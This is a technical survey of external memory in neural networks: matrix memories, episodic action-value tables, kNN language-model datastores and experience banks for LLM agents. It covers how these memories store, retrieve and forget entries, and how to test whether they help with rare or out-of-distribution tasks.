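# External memory and generalisation to rare and out-of-distribution tasks

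## What an external memory is, and what counts as a rare or new task

An external memory is a store of entries that a neural network keeps outside its ordinary weights and reads when it makes a prediction. Researchers have added such stores to image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, often hoping to improve how the network handles rare or new inputs. This improvement is hard to test because "new" can mean several things, and because a memory can speed up learning without improving the end result.

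ALFWorld is a text-only simulation of household chores. A language model reads a description of a room, types an action such as opening a cabinet, reads what happened, and continues until it finishes the chore or runs out of steps. Suppose the model has trained on cleaning chores, and its designers have saved a transcript of each one in an experience bank, a store of past attempts kept as text. Now it has to heat an apple. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet et al., 2026) uses this difference between cleaning and heating to explain the term "unseen task". Before the model acts, the system turns the request into a query, a vector used for searching, and compares it with the key of every transcript, the vector used to find that transcript. It then copies the values of the nearest few entries, here the transcripts themselves, into the prompt. These transcripts show how to look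 for an apple and how to word a command, but they are all about cleaning and none of them involves a microwave.

### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in a store

The model's other source of knowledge is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts by gradient descent. For each example, the training procedure measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight also affects the model's responses to many other inputs, so a change made for one example alters those responses too.

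A linear model shows why it is hard to learn quickly from one example without disturbing earlier learning. Suppose the model predicts w·x for an input x and is trained on the squared error ½(y − w·x)². If the error on a new example is e = y − w·x, one step with learning rate η adds ηex to the weights. The prediction on x moves by ηe‖x‖², and the prediction on any other input x′ moves by ηe(x·x′). For inputs of length 1 and η = 0.01, one step removes 1% of the new example's error, and a hundred steps on that example remove about 63%. With η = 1, one step removes the whole error, but the prediction on an older input with x·x′ = 0.5 moves by half that error, even if it was already correct. Deep networks are not linear, but they face the same trade-off. *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), a paper on game-playing agents, says that high learning rates cause catastrophic interference, the abrupt loss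 of what the network learned earlier, while low ones make it slow to learn from experience. An example that appears twice in a large training set gets two small updates among a great many for other examples.

Writing to a store takes one operation and leaves the other entries unchanged. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) require that the entries of such a store be stable and separately addressable, and that the number of parameters not grow with the size of the memory. In their design, the weights learn slowly, across many tasks, how to represent inputs and look things up, while the store links a new image to its label after a single presentation. The store still depends on the weights, which produce the keys and queries and turn what is retrieved into a prediction.

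*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an operator can revise or delete a single record in an external store, whereas knowledge spread across weights is hard to locate and harder to remove. However, knowledge in weights needs no lookup and may carry over to cases beyond the one that prompted the update. A useful entry can also go unused while still in the store if it ranks too low in the search results for the model to see it.

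One alternative to external memory is to train the new fact into the model's weights. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned on a single piece of knowledge usually generalise poorly from it and make weak use of its implications. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on twenty invented facts, one after another. At the end, it correctly answered between 1% and 46% of questions on the earlier facts. It reached 46% when trained on 24 varied examples per fact instead of one repeated statement. Weights can therefore take in a single fact much better than simple repetition suggests, but someone has to produce the varied examples.

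### Memory for one episode and memory that lasts

Working memory holds information from the current episode, and the system wipes it when the episode ends. Persistent memory carries experience from one episode or task to later ones. Much of the older evidence on external memory concerns working memory, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence about persistent memory.

In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, for example, a network sees a series of handwritten characters from a few classes, with each label arriving one step late. Each episode assigns labels to classes at random, so the weights cannot memorise the pairing. To do well, the network must save an image, attach the label when it arrives, and find the pair again when a similar character appears. The researchers clear the memory between episodes. When they left the old entries in place, learning slowed markedly in the five-class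 version, as one would expect, since the old labels were now wrong. Success on this task is evidence that the weights have learned a good general procedure for storing and retrieving information, but not that memories of past episodes help with the next one, because the design makes those memories useless.

The name of a memory store is a poor guide to how long it keeps information, so it is more useful to check what the store still contains when a new task begins. In psychology, episodic memory is a long-lasting record of personal experience. *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) gave an agent an "episodic" store that is erased at the end of every episode, which makes it working memory. With language models, the confusion is over the context window, the text a model can read at once. *Memory for Autonomous LLM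 Agents* (2026) counts everything in that window as working memory, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) warns against mistaking a long window for durable memory. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test for agents that answer questions about building models, likewise uses "long-term" only for information kept from one session to the next.

An external memory can store information in forms other than a raw transcript. An agent that handles customer returns might keep records of individual requests, a rule drawn from hundreds of them (damaged goods reported within a week qualify for express replacement), or a script for processing a return. A rule or script is more likely to fit a new case than one customer's record, but it can leave out an important detail.

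### Three kinds of unfamiliar task

If the household agent has a persistent memory, the same request to heat an apple can test three different things, depending on what the training data contained and what the memory holds at the time.

| Test condition | Training data | Memory at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Rare case | Thousands of cleaning chores, two heating chores | Transcripts of all of them |
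| Shifted domain, refilled memory | Cleaning chores only | A few newly collected heating transcripts |
| New task, no relevant entries | Cleaning chores only | Cleaning transcripts only |

A rare case appears in both the model's training data and its external memory, and the question is whether the memory preserves something that gradient training lost. Studying this requires counting how often each case appears in the training data. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight language models on English Wikipedia and counted, for each of a large set of facts, the sentences that mention both the subject and the object. The count is rough, since a sentence can mention both without stating the fact. The models' accuracy ranged from 26% to 33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 matches and from 79% to 89% on the rest. None of the models had an external memory,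 so the gap measures how much one could help.

When the memory is refilled with examples from a new kind of task, the task is out of distribution for the weights, meaning that it comes from a source or task family that the training data did not cover, but it is not out of distribution for the memory. Ferraz and colleagues assume that someone can collect a small set of transcripts from the new kind of task, and their sparse version has five for each task type. An agent that succeeds this way has adapted to a new domain without retraining, which is very useful in practice, but it got the solution from the new transcripts rather than from its old experience.

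Only the last row tests whether stored experience helps with a new kind of task. The cleaning transcripts can help only through what the tasks share, such as the form of the commands or the sub-steps common to heating and cleaning. They can also mislead the agent. Researchers call it negative transfer when an agent does worse with stored experience than without it.

The literature often calls all three "unseen". ALFWorld's official unseen split has 134 episodes in new rooms, with the same six types of chore as the training set. *ElasticMem* (2026) calls it a stricter out-of-distribution test, but only the rooms are out of distribution. Ferraz and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning nearly saturated that split, concluded that it was too close to the training data, and built their own by withholding whole task types. In *MemSkill* (2026), the episodes that fill the memory and the episodes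 that test it do not overlap, but they come from the same task type, so the test tasks are held out but still familiar in kind. *MemCo* (2026) defines an unseen environment relative to one agent, so the shared memory may already contain what other agents learned there, which makes this a case of refilled memory.

A related difficulty with agents that search for a goal on a map is that a new goal may lie between familiar ones. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a chessboard. If the training goals are all on black squares, every white square is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between the familiar squares around it. The paper's own test puts training goals near the centre of the map and test goals near the edge, so the agent must extrapolate. Faulkner and colleagues tested both interpolation and extrapolation by training on small and large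 versions of each task, then testing on a medium version and an extra-large one.

Near-duplicate test tasks are a particular problem when a system has a memory, because finding the nearest stored entry and repeating its answer will look like generalisation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore recommends that evaluators separate near-duplicates, new variants within a known family, and distinct tasks that share only some structure, and keep test answers out of the store.

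### Learning faster and ending up better

Even on a well-chosen test, a memory can help in two ways. It can let the network reach a given score with less training, or raise the score at which the network levels off. The invented figures below are success rates on held-out heating chores for an agent without memory and two agents with different memories.

| Training episodes | No memory | Memory A | Memory B |
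|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 58% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 500,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Memory A helps a lot early in training but gives no lasting advantage. Memory B doesn't help for the first 20,000 episodes, perhaps because the network must first learn what to save and how to search, but it then raises the agent's performance to a level that the others never reach. Researchers who stopped at 5,000 episodes would conclude that only A helps.

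Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward, has standard names for the quantities read off such curves. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines jumpstart as initial performance, time to threshold as the training needed to reach a set score, and asymptotic performance as the final level. Jumpstart with no training on the target task is zero-shot success, as *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) notes, and it is the first row of the table. The choice of threshold matters because memory A reaches 55% at least several times faster than no memory but never reaches 70%.

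Filling the memory also takes training. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which leaves earlier training out of the learning curve, from strong transfer, which includes it. If memory A took 50,000 episodes of earlier chores to fill, its head start disappears under strong transfer, unless those episodes would have happened anyway.

Some researchers expected faster learning to be the main benefit. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016), drawing on theories of the hippocampus, presents stored instances as a quick, rough guide to action while a slower, more general system trains. If speed were the only benefit, a memory would matter less as training went on, except on rare tasks. When the training data contain two heating chores and will never contain more, the agent stays at the start of its learning curve for that task, so learning faster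 from those two examples means performing better. The distinction between learning speed and final performance matters most when relevant data keep arriving, or when the task is new and the memory holds nothing like it.

### The comparisons a sound study needs

The obvious baseline is the same system trained without a memory. A second one keeps the memory during training and empties it at test time. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* writes the benefit at time t as the gap between an agent that keeps its accumulated state and an agent reset to none, on matched tasks:

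ΔP(t) = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t)

Both baselines are necessary because they can give different results. A network that has learned to rely on its memory may do worse with the memory emptied than a network that never had one, in which case the drop in performance overstates the memory's benefit. Conversely, access to a memory during training may improve the weights themselves, so that emptying it later lowers performance only slightly even though the memory helped.

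For language models, another question is whether a gain comes from the relevant entries or merely from extra text in the prompt. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) includes one condition that fills the prompt with randomly chosen passages and another that supplies the entire history. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that store distilled lessons, which compares them with an agent given the raw record of the earlier attempt to see whether distilling helped.

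A fair baseline also needs equal resources. Some memory designs add trainable parameters, and most add computation through searching, longer prompts or extra model calls to write the entries. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models of the same architecture did better on low-frequency facts, so a network with memory and more parameters could beat a smaller one on rare cases because of its size rather than its memory. The baseline should have the same parameter count or compute budget as the network with memory, whichever the memory increases.

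Everything else should stay fixed, and this is where studies go wrong in practice. Wang compared Mem0, a system that uses a language model to extract memories from conversations, with plain retrieval. Mem0 led by 11 points, but trailed by about one after Wang gave the baseline a better embedding model (the network that turns text into search vectors). Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, report that an apparent 37-point gain in their own system came from fixing the answer-reading code in only one arm. In another case, a rerun retrieved its own earlier answers to the same questions. They also argue that benchmarks of unrelated questions, each supplied with its own evidence, can hardly show a benefit from accumulated experience, because nothing learned on one question applies to the next.

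Finally, the scores have to be split by rarity or by task family. If 5% of test items are rare and the memory adds 20 points on those alone, the average rises by only one point, which is easy to miss in noisy results. A sizeable average gain may also come entirely from common cases. The scores also need to be split by coverage, the extent to which the store holds entries relevant to the case at hand. In the corrected experiment by Son and colleagues, the memory could return something for only about a quarter of the questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends making the main comparison on the tasks for which the store had a real chance to help. That subset is right for judging whether retrieval works, but it leaves out the tasks for which the store had nothing relevant. Those have to be scored separately to learn anything about new kinds of task.

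## How experience is stored, indexed and retrieved

An external memory needs a way to write entries and a way to find them again. Research on rare and new tasks draws heavily on four designs: a matrix that a network learns to read and write, a table of action values for a game-playing agent, a datastore of next words for a language model, and a bank of a language-model agent's past attempts. In all four, a read returns some combination of the entries most similar to the query. How the read turns similarity into an answer largely determines how the system handles unfamiliar inputs.

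### A matrix that the network learns to use

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) attached a matrix of numbers to a neural network as its working memory. Each row holds one vector, and the network, called the controller, reads and writes rows as it processes an input.

To read, the controller produces a key vector k and a positive number β, the key strength. The system computes the cosine similarity K between k and each row M(i). This is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. The read then converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the rows:

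w(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σ_j exp(β K[k, M(j)])

r = Σ_i w(i) M(i)

Suppose three rows have similarities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With β = 1, their weights are about 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22, and the read returns a mixture of all three. With β = 10, the first row gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

Each row acts as both key and value, so the controller can search with part of a row and retrieve the rest. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, showed this on a map of the London Underground, using a successor design called the differentiable neural computer. The network received the map's links one at a time and wrote each to its own row as a station, the next station and the line between them. It was then given a starting station and a list of lines, and had to follow the route. At the last step, it searched with a key containing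 an origin and a line, and retrieved the row that also contained the destination, Tottenham Court Road.

A write first erases and then adds. The controller produces weights w over the rows, an erase vector e with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a:

M(i) ← M(i) ∘ (1 − w(i) e) + w(i) a

Here ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A row holding (0.2, 0.8) with a write weight of 0.9 becomes (0.92, 0.08) when e is (1, 1) and a is (1, 0). A row with weight zero doesn't change.

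Similarity is not the only way to pick a row. The Neural Turing Machine can shift its focus to an adjacent row, which lets it step through a list in consecutive rows. The differentiable neural computer instead records the order of its writes in a link matrix L, where L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote row i directly after row j. Multiplying L by the previous read weights moves the focus to whatever the network wrote next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back. A read blends the backward weights b, the similarity weights c and the forward weights f, in proportions that the controller sets and that sum to one:

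w = π₁ b + π₂ c + π₃ f

The newer design also tracks which rows are free, so a new write need not land on a row still in use.

All of these operations are differentiable, except for small jumps when the free rows are sorted, which the designers ignore. Gradient descent can therefore train the controller to decide what to save and how to look for it, but this training takes many episodes.

### A table of action values

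The game-playing agent in *Neural Episodic Control* stores every experience by a fixed rule, because its designers expected that learning when to write to memory would take too long.

The agent plays Atari video games and keeps a separate table for each action, with up to 500,000 entries per table. A key encodes a screen. The matching value estimates the total future reward from taking that action there. To choose an action, a convolutional network, a type suited to images, turns the current screen into a vector h. For each action, the agent finds the 50 stored keys closest to h and averages their values, giving closer keys more weight:

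Q(s, a) = Σ_i w_i v_i

w_i = k(h, h_i) / Σ_j k(h, h_j), with k(h, h_i) = 1 / (‖h − h_i‖² + δ)

The small constant δ = 0.001 keeps the weight finite when the match is exact. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. The agent's designers considered a Gaussian kernel, which falls off exponentially with squared distance. They rejected it because, when every neighbour is far away, it puts nearly all the weight on the closest one, whereas inverse distance spreads the weight out.

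The agent can write an entry only after it has seen what followed. The value adds up the next N = 100 rewards, each discounted by a factor γ per step, and then the memory's own estimate of everything after that:

Q^(N)(s_t, a_t) = Σ_{j=0}^{N−1} γ^j r_{t+j} + γ^N max_a′ Q(s_{t+N}, a′)

The agent appends the pair (h, Q^(N)) to the table for the action it took, unless the key h is already there. In that case, it moves the old value towards the new one with the update Q_i ← Q_i + α(Q^(N) − Q_i). The rate α can be high because this write changes only one entry. Meanwhile, gradient descent slowly adjusts the convolutional network and the stored keys and values.

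The network that produces the keys determines which screens count as similar. An earlier agent, *Model-Free Episodic Control*, measured distance on random projections of the pixels, which cannot pick out the few pixels that may determine the best move. Another version took its keys from a network trained to model the screen, so details such as the score display affected the distance. Neural Episodic Control trains its key network on reward, which pushes it to separate screens that require different actions.

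### A datastore of next words

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added a memory to an already trained language model and called the result kNN-LM, after k-nearest-neighbour search. They built the memory by running the model once over a body of text and saving a key-value pair for each token (a word or piece of a word). The key is the model's internal vector for the text so far, and the value is the token that came next. In their main experiment, the memory held 103 million entries from the same Wikipedia text the model was trained on.

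Of several internal vectors tested as keys, the best was the 1,024-number vector that enters the network's last feed-forward block, with a validation perplexity of 16.06. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Using the network's final output vector as the key gave 17.07, and the model without a datastore scored 17.96.

To read, the system encodes the current text x, finds the k = 1,024 nearest keys, and weights each by the exponential of minus its distance d_i, here the squared Euclidean distance. It then adds up the weights of neighbours that carry the same token y:

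p_kNN(y | x) = Σ_{i: v_i = y} exp(−d_i) / Σ_j exp(−d_j)

The final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

Suppose λ = 0.25, the best value on Wikipedia text, and the search returns only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, with the tokens A, B and A. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.553, so p_kNN(A) = 0.418/0.553 ≈ 0.755. If the language model alone gives A a probability of 0.10, the mixture gives 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.264. A token that none of the neighbours have gets no probability from the memory, so if the model alone gives it 0.08, the mixture gives 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06.

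The nearest-neighbour distribution p_kNN has to be mixed with the language model's own distribution. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) point out in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* that p_kNN on its own has infinite perplexity, because it gives the correct token zero probability whenever none of the retrieved neighbours has that token as its target.

Mixing also makes the possible losses much smaller than the possible gains. With λ = 0.25, the probability of the correct token can never fall by more than a quarter. But if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 and every neighbour carries that token, the probability rises to about 0.25, a 250-fold increase. This helps explain why, in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021), mixing in the neighbours improved the average score on Wikipedia text even though it lowered the probability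 of the correct token 61% of the time. The biggest gains are possible where the model's own probability for the correct token is lowest, which is often the case for rare words.

The protection weakens as λ grows. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.65 worked best when the datastore came from a new domain, and He and colleagues used 0.9 for legal text. At 0.9, unhelpful neighbours can cut the probability of the correct token by a factor of ten.

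### A bank of past attempts

Ferraz and colleagues store the full, unsummarised transcript τ_i of one attempt as each entry's value. A scripted expert produced most of the transcripts, and the memory bank includes the expert's failures. An embedding model φ computes each entry's key from either the whole transcript or just its task description.

To read, the system embeds a query q and picks the K entries with the highest dot products:

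(τ¹, …, τᴷ) = the K transcripts with the largest φ(q) · φ(τ_i)

It pastes these into the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the model's input, and labels them as successes or failures where it can. The language model then writes its next action from the pasted block m and the history h_t of the current episode:

a_t ~ π(· | m, h_t)

How much each transcript affects the action depends on how the language model processes its prompt, rather than on λ or a weighted average. The model can therefore use part of a transcript and ignore the rest, but it is not guaranteed to ignore an irrelevant one.

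The system can search once, using the task description, or at every step, using the episode so far. Searching at every step can find transcripts that help with the current sub-step, but the model must process the whole prompt again each time, and the agent's earlier actions stay in its history after the transcripts that prompted them are gone. With four transcripts from a bank that covered every task type, one language model did better on the easier household chores when the system searched at every step rather than once (71% against 63%), but worse on the harder ones (56% against 65%). Prompt length and the cost of running the model grow roughly in line with the number of transcripts retrieved, so Ferraz and colleagues used two in their later experiments.

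### Searching a large store

The simplest search, used by the Neural Turing Machine, compares the query with every key, so it becomes slow as the memory grows. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that a single training pass took 12 seconds with a million rows. Their own version reads only a few of the nearest rows, typically four or eight, and takes 7 milliseconds. On three of the original Neural Turing Machine tasks, it learned about as efficiently as the full version or better.

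Some memory systems use k-d trees or locality-sensitive hashing to find the nearest rows without checking them all. A k-d tree, which Neural Episodic Control uses, repeatedly divides the space of keys so that a search follows only a few branches. Locality-sensitive hashing puts vectors that are close together into the same bucket with high probability. Both searches are approximate because they can miss a nearest neighbour that lies just across a boundary.

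A datastore for a language model can take up a lot of space. At 16 bits per number, 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers take about 200 GB. Khandelwal and colleagues used Faiss, an open-source search library that clusters the keys to speed up search and compresses them to save space.

An inverted file index groups the keys into clusters and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the query. Khandelwal and colleagues learned 4,096 cluster centres from a random sample of a million keys and searched the 32 closest clusters for each query. If the clusters are of similar size, that is less than 1% of the store.

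Product quantisation compresses the keys by cutting each vector into pieces and replacing each piece with the number of its closest match in a short list of typical pieces. *Protriever* (2025), a system that searches databases of protein sequences, uses 32 pieces and 256 typical pieces to match each against, so each piece takes 8 bits and a whole key takes 32 bytes. Khandelwal and colleagues compressed their keys to 64 bytes, which reduces 200 GB to about 7 GB. *The Faiss library* (2024) recommends choosing an index first by the memory limit, then by secondary considerations such as build time.

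The compressed keys give only approximate distances, and small errors matter because the distances enter the read-out through an exponential. An error of 0.5 in one distance changes that neighbour's weight by a factor of about 1.6. Khandelwal and colleagues improved their validation perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06 by recomputing the distances to the retrieved neighbours with full-precision keys. He and colleagues compared the two versions on test text and weighed the gain against speed:

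| System on Wikipedia test text | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 18.66 | 3,847 |
| kNN-LM, approximate distances | 16.65 | 277 |
| kNN-LM, exact distances read from disk | 16.12 | under 1 |
| kNN-LM, keys shortened to 512 numbers | 16.40 | 991 |

The last row uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the keys vary most. This method improved both speed and accuracy. Shortening the keys to fewer than 256 numbers made predictions much worse, and with fewer than 128 the memory no longer helped.

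Using a different tokeniser and their own base model, Xu and colleagues instead found that exact search did worse than approximate search, with a perplexity of 19.74 against 19.17. The model alone scored 21.75. Part of the reason is the temperature, which divides the distances before the exponential and so controls how sharply the weights favour the closest neighbour. When they tuned the temperature, exact distances did better than approximate ones on the full datastore, but choosing the neighbours exactly still did slightly worse than choosing them approximately. They suggest that slightly inexact search prevents overfitting, since the datastore contains the same text that trained the model. If so, the benefit is less likely when the datastore contains new text.

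These figures are averages over all tokens, so they could hide worse results for rare entries. When the cluster centres come from a sample of about one key in a hundred, a context that occurs twice in the text will usually have no centre of its own. Its two entries will end up in a cluster of mostly different contexts, and the search might skip that cluster.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, store sentence pairs as text instead of building a large datastore in advance. A datastore built from 467,000 pairs of legal sentences took up 37 GB, while the sentences themselves took less than 100 MB. For each sentence to translate, a word-based search engine finds 64 similar pairs. The system keeps at most 16 of them and runs the translation model over those to build a small temporary datastore. The average BLEU score (higher is better)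 over four domains was 46.4, compared with 45.5 for the full datastore. The approach depends on the right examples sharing words with the new sentence.

### When the store holds nothing relevant

Suppose the three neighbours in the earlier example were at distances 101, 102 and 103 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Each weight and their sum would shrink by the same factor, exp(−100), so the factor would cancel. p_kNN(A) would still be 0.755 and the mixture would still give A a probability of 0.264, even though the neighbours would be extremely far away.

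This happens because the read-out is normalised, so its weights sum to one however poor the matches are. Other designs have versions of the same problem. In the table below, the numbers serve as squared distances for kNN-LM and Neural Episodic Control, and as a ranking from closest to farthest for the experience bank.

| Read-out | Distances 1, 2, 3 | Distances 101, 102, 103 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | weights 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | weights 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
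| Neural Episodic Control | weights 0.545, 0.273, 0.182 | weights 0.337, 0.333, 0.330 |
| Experience bank with K = 2 | the closest two transcripts | the same two transcripts |

With inverse-distance weights, the result drifts towards a plain average of the neighbours' values as the query moves away from them, and that average looks like any other estimate. The Neural Turing Machine's similarity weights, like kNN-LM's, depend only on the differences between similarities, so similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 give the same weights as 0.1, −0.7 and −0.8. The differentiable neural computer's similarity weights always sum to one, but its forward and backward weights may sum to less, and the remainder stands for reading nothing.

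The effect of retrieval on an unfamiliar input depends on what else contributes to the output. In kNN-LM, the language model's share of the prediction limits the damage, but that share is smallest at the high values of λ that suit a new domain. With λ = 0.9, a datastore of legal text would make predictions for a paragraph about cooking much worse. Neural Episodic Control has no second estimate, so on an unfamiliar screen it averages the rewards from 50 unrelated screens for each action and picks the action with the highest average. The language-model agent's prompt includes K transcripts whether or not any of them are useful, though the agent can at least read them.

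### Deciding when to trust the neighbours

The distances themselves do show that something is wrong, and only the normalisation discards them. One remedy is to make λ depend on the distance d₀ to the nearest neighbour. Dai and colleagues use

λ = max(0, 1 − d₀/τ)

with τ = 100. For the nearest distances in the example, 1 and 101, the rule gives λ = 0.99 and λ = 0, so the memory dominates the first prediction and has no effect on the second. In their system with 16 sentence pairs, this rule raised the average translation score from 42.3 to 46.4. It did not help everywhere, since the score on translations of the Koran fell from 20.5 to 19.5.

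Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, sort validation queries by how similar the nearest neighbour is, divide them into 32 equal groups, and tune a separate λ, the weight given to retrieved neighbours, for each group. On Wikipedia test text, this lowered perplexity from 16.12 with a fixed λ to 15.50. They then removed from the datastore any passage that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text. The adaptive version scored 18.03 and the fixed version 18.05, against 18.65 for the model alone. The adaptive version's earlier gain came mostly from relying more on very close matches.

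He and colleagues trained a small gating network to predict λ before each search, and skipped the search when the prediction was low. The gate's inputs include the model's internal vector for the context, its confidence, and counts of how many different words followed the most recent ones in the training text. Skipping half the searches left perplexity almost unchanged (16.67 against 16.65) and nearly doubled the speed. On legal text, which the language model had not trained on, the gate could skip only 10% of searches before accuracy suffered.

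A gate that decides before the search can estimate whether the model needs help, but not whether the store contains anything relevant. An unfamiliar input is likely to leave the model uncertain, so the gate would call for a search even if the store had nothing useful. The rules of Dai and Drozdov use the neighbours but ignore the model's confidence. *kNN-Adapter* (2023) computes λ from both the retrieved neighbours and the language model's probabilities. In one version it sets a different λ for each candidate token, so the system can rely on the memory for some tokens and on the model for others.

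All of these rules rely on unfamiliar inputs being far from the stored keys. Whether they are depends on the network that computes the keys, which was trained on familiar inputs. A request to heat an apple shares most of its words with a request to clean an apple, so an embedding model may place the two close together. A distance threshold would then accept the cleaning transcript. Retrieval can also find a close match for the situation and still lead to the wrong action.

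### What to put in an entry

The designs differ in how much of an experience each entry keeps. kNN-LM saves each next token exactly as it appeared. Neural Episodic Control reduces 100 steps of play to a single number, the estimated reward. That number is useful only while the goal stays the same, because the table doesn't keep the steps needed to estimate the reward for a new goal. A transcript keeps the steps, so an agent with a new goal can reuse the parts that apply, such as how to search a kitchen.

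Summaries save space, but they work only where the entries are redundant. He and colleagues tried two ways of merging entries in a datastore. In one, they clustered the keys that led to the same next word and stored only the cluster averages. This cut the datastore to a fifth of its size but performed worse than the language model with no memory, probably because many keys were far from the average that replaced them. In the other, they merged entries only if they were close neighbours with the same next word. This removed 40% of the entries and raised perplexity only from 16.65 to 16.86. The same merging raised perplexity more on the legal datastore, from 12.64 to 13.33, and He and colleagues suspect that this smaller store had less repetition to remove. Rare cases have little repetition by definition, so performance on them may suffer most when a system replaces examples with averages.

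Instead of a raw transcript, a language-model agent can store a summary of the attempt, a lesson such as "look for food in the fridge first", or a skill, which is a reusable procedure with blanks for the object and the place. These are shorter, so more of them fit in a prompt. However, the model can write a wrong lesson, which then affects every task that retrieves it. An abstract lesson may also be harder to find, since a request about an apple may share little with a rule about food. A system can avoid this by searching on one form and returning another. When Ferraz and colleagues search only once per task, they match on short task descriptions and return full transcripts.

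Ferraz and colleagues also collected published results for several of these forms on ALFWorld, the household simulation, all with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The model completed 30% of the tasks without memory, 35% with A-MEM's compact notes, 43% with Reflexion's written reflections on the agent's attempts, and 84% with raw transcripts. They caution that the figures come from different papers with different set-ups. Their transcripts came from a scripted expert, whereas Reflexion works from the agent's own attempts, so the experience differed in quality as well as form. The test was also ALFWorld's official unseen split, where the familiar types of chore favour raw transcripts.

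## How a memory updates and forgets what it holds

A large memory takes up space and slows down searches, so most designs fix a maximum size. Once the memory is full, a new entry has to replace an old one, merge with one, or be discarded.

For common cases it matters little which entry goes. If an agent loses one transcript of a cleaning chore, it will soon have another. Suppose a memory of M entries gains one entry per step and always discards the oldest. If a case comes up with probability p at each step, the chance that it returns before its entry disappears is

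1 − (1 − p)^M

With M = 1,000, this is more than 99.99% for a case that makes up one step in a hundred, and about 10% for a case that makes up one step in ten thousand. Keeping the entries that the system reads most often doesn't solve the problem, because read frequency measures how often the system needs an entry, not how much the entry helps each time. An entry for a rare case may help a lot, because the weights have learned little about that case.

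### Rules for choosing what to discard

The differentiable neural computer, the network with a learned memory matrix, keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row raises its usage. Only the controller can lower it again, by opening a "free gate" f on a row that it has just read with weight r(i):

u(i) ← [u(i) + w(i) − u(i) w(i)] × (1 − f r(i))

Here w(i) is the weight of the last write, and with several read heads there is one such factor for each. To place a new entry, the system sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the j-th row in that order the weight

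a(j) = (1 − u(j)) × u(1) × … × u(j − 1)

Rows with usage 0.2, 0.9 and 1 get weights of 0.8, 0.02 and 0. If every row has usage 1, all the weights are zero, and the network can't claim a new row until it frees one. Usage doesn't decay with time, so a row the network never reads stays in use until the episode ends, unless the controller overwrites it.

Freeing a row in this design lowers its usage number but leaves its contents in place. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, note that a similarity search can still find the old contents and confuse them with newer ones. They tested the network on copying many sequences one after another, with too few rows to hold them all, and the original design failed as the number of sequences grew. They changed the design to erase a row's contents when its usage falls and sharpened the links between consecutive writes.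 The new version copied the sequences without error.

Santoro and colleagues let usage fade instead. At each step the system multiplies every row's usage by a decay factor γ, then adds the latest read and write weights:

u_t = γ u_{t−1} + r_t + w_t

A learned gate then divides each write between the row the network has just read, which updates an existing entry, and the least-used row, which the system first sets to zero. This method is called "least recently used access", but usage also depends on how often a row is read. With γ = 0.9, ten consecutive reads ending ten steps ago give a row a usage of about 2.3, while a single read on the previous step gives 0.9. A row that the network wrote once and never read again soon has one of the lowest usage values.

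Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Remember Rare Events*, built a memory that lasts through the whole of training, and gave each entry a key, a label and an age. When a training example arrives with key q and correct label v, the system finds the nearest stored key K. If that entry's label is v, the system merges the example into it and resets its age to 0:

K ← (q + K) / ‖q + K‖

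If the label is wrong, the system writes (q, v) over one of the oldest entries, with a little randomness in the choice. The age of every entry it didn't change increases by 1. Each merge roughly halves the contribution of all earlier examples, so after five merges the first example makes up about 3% of the key. The key of a common case is therefore an average weighted towards recent examples, while a case seen only twice has a key that is still about half the original.

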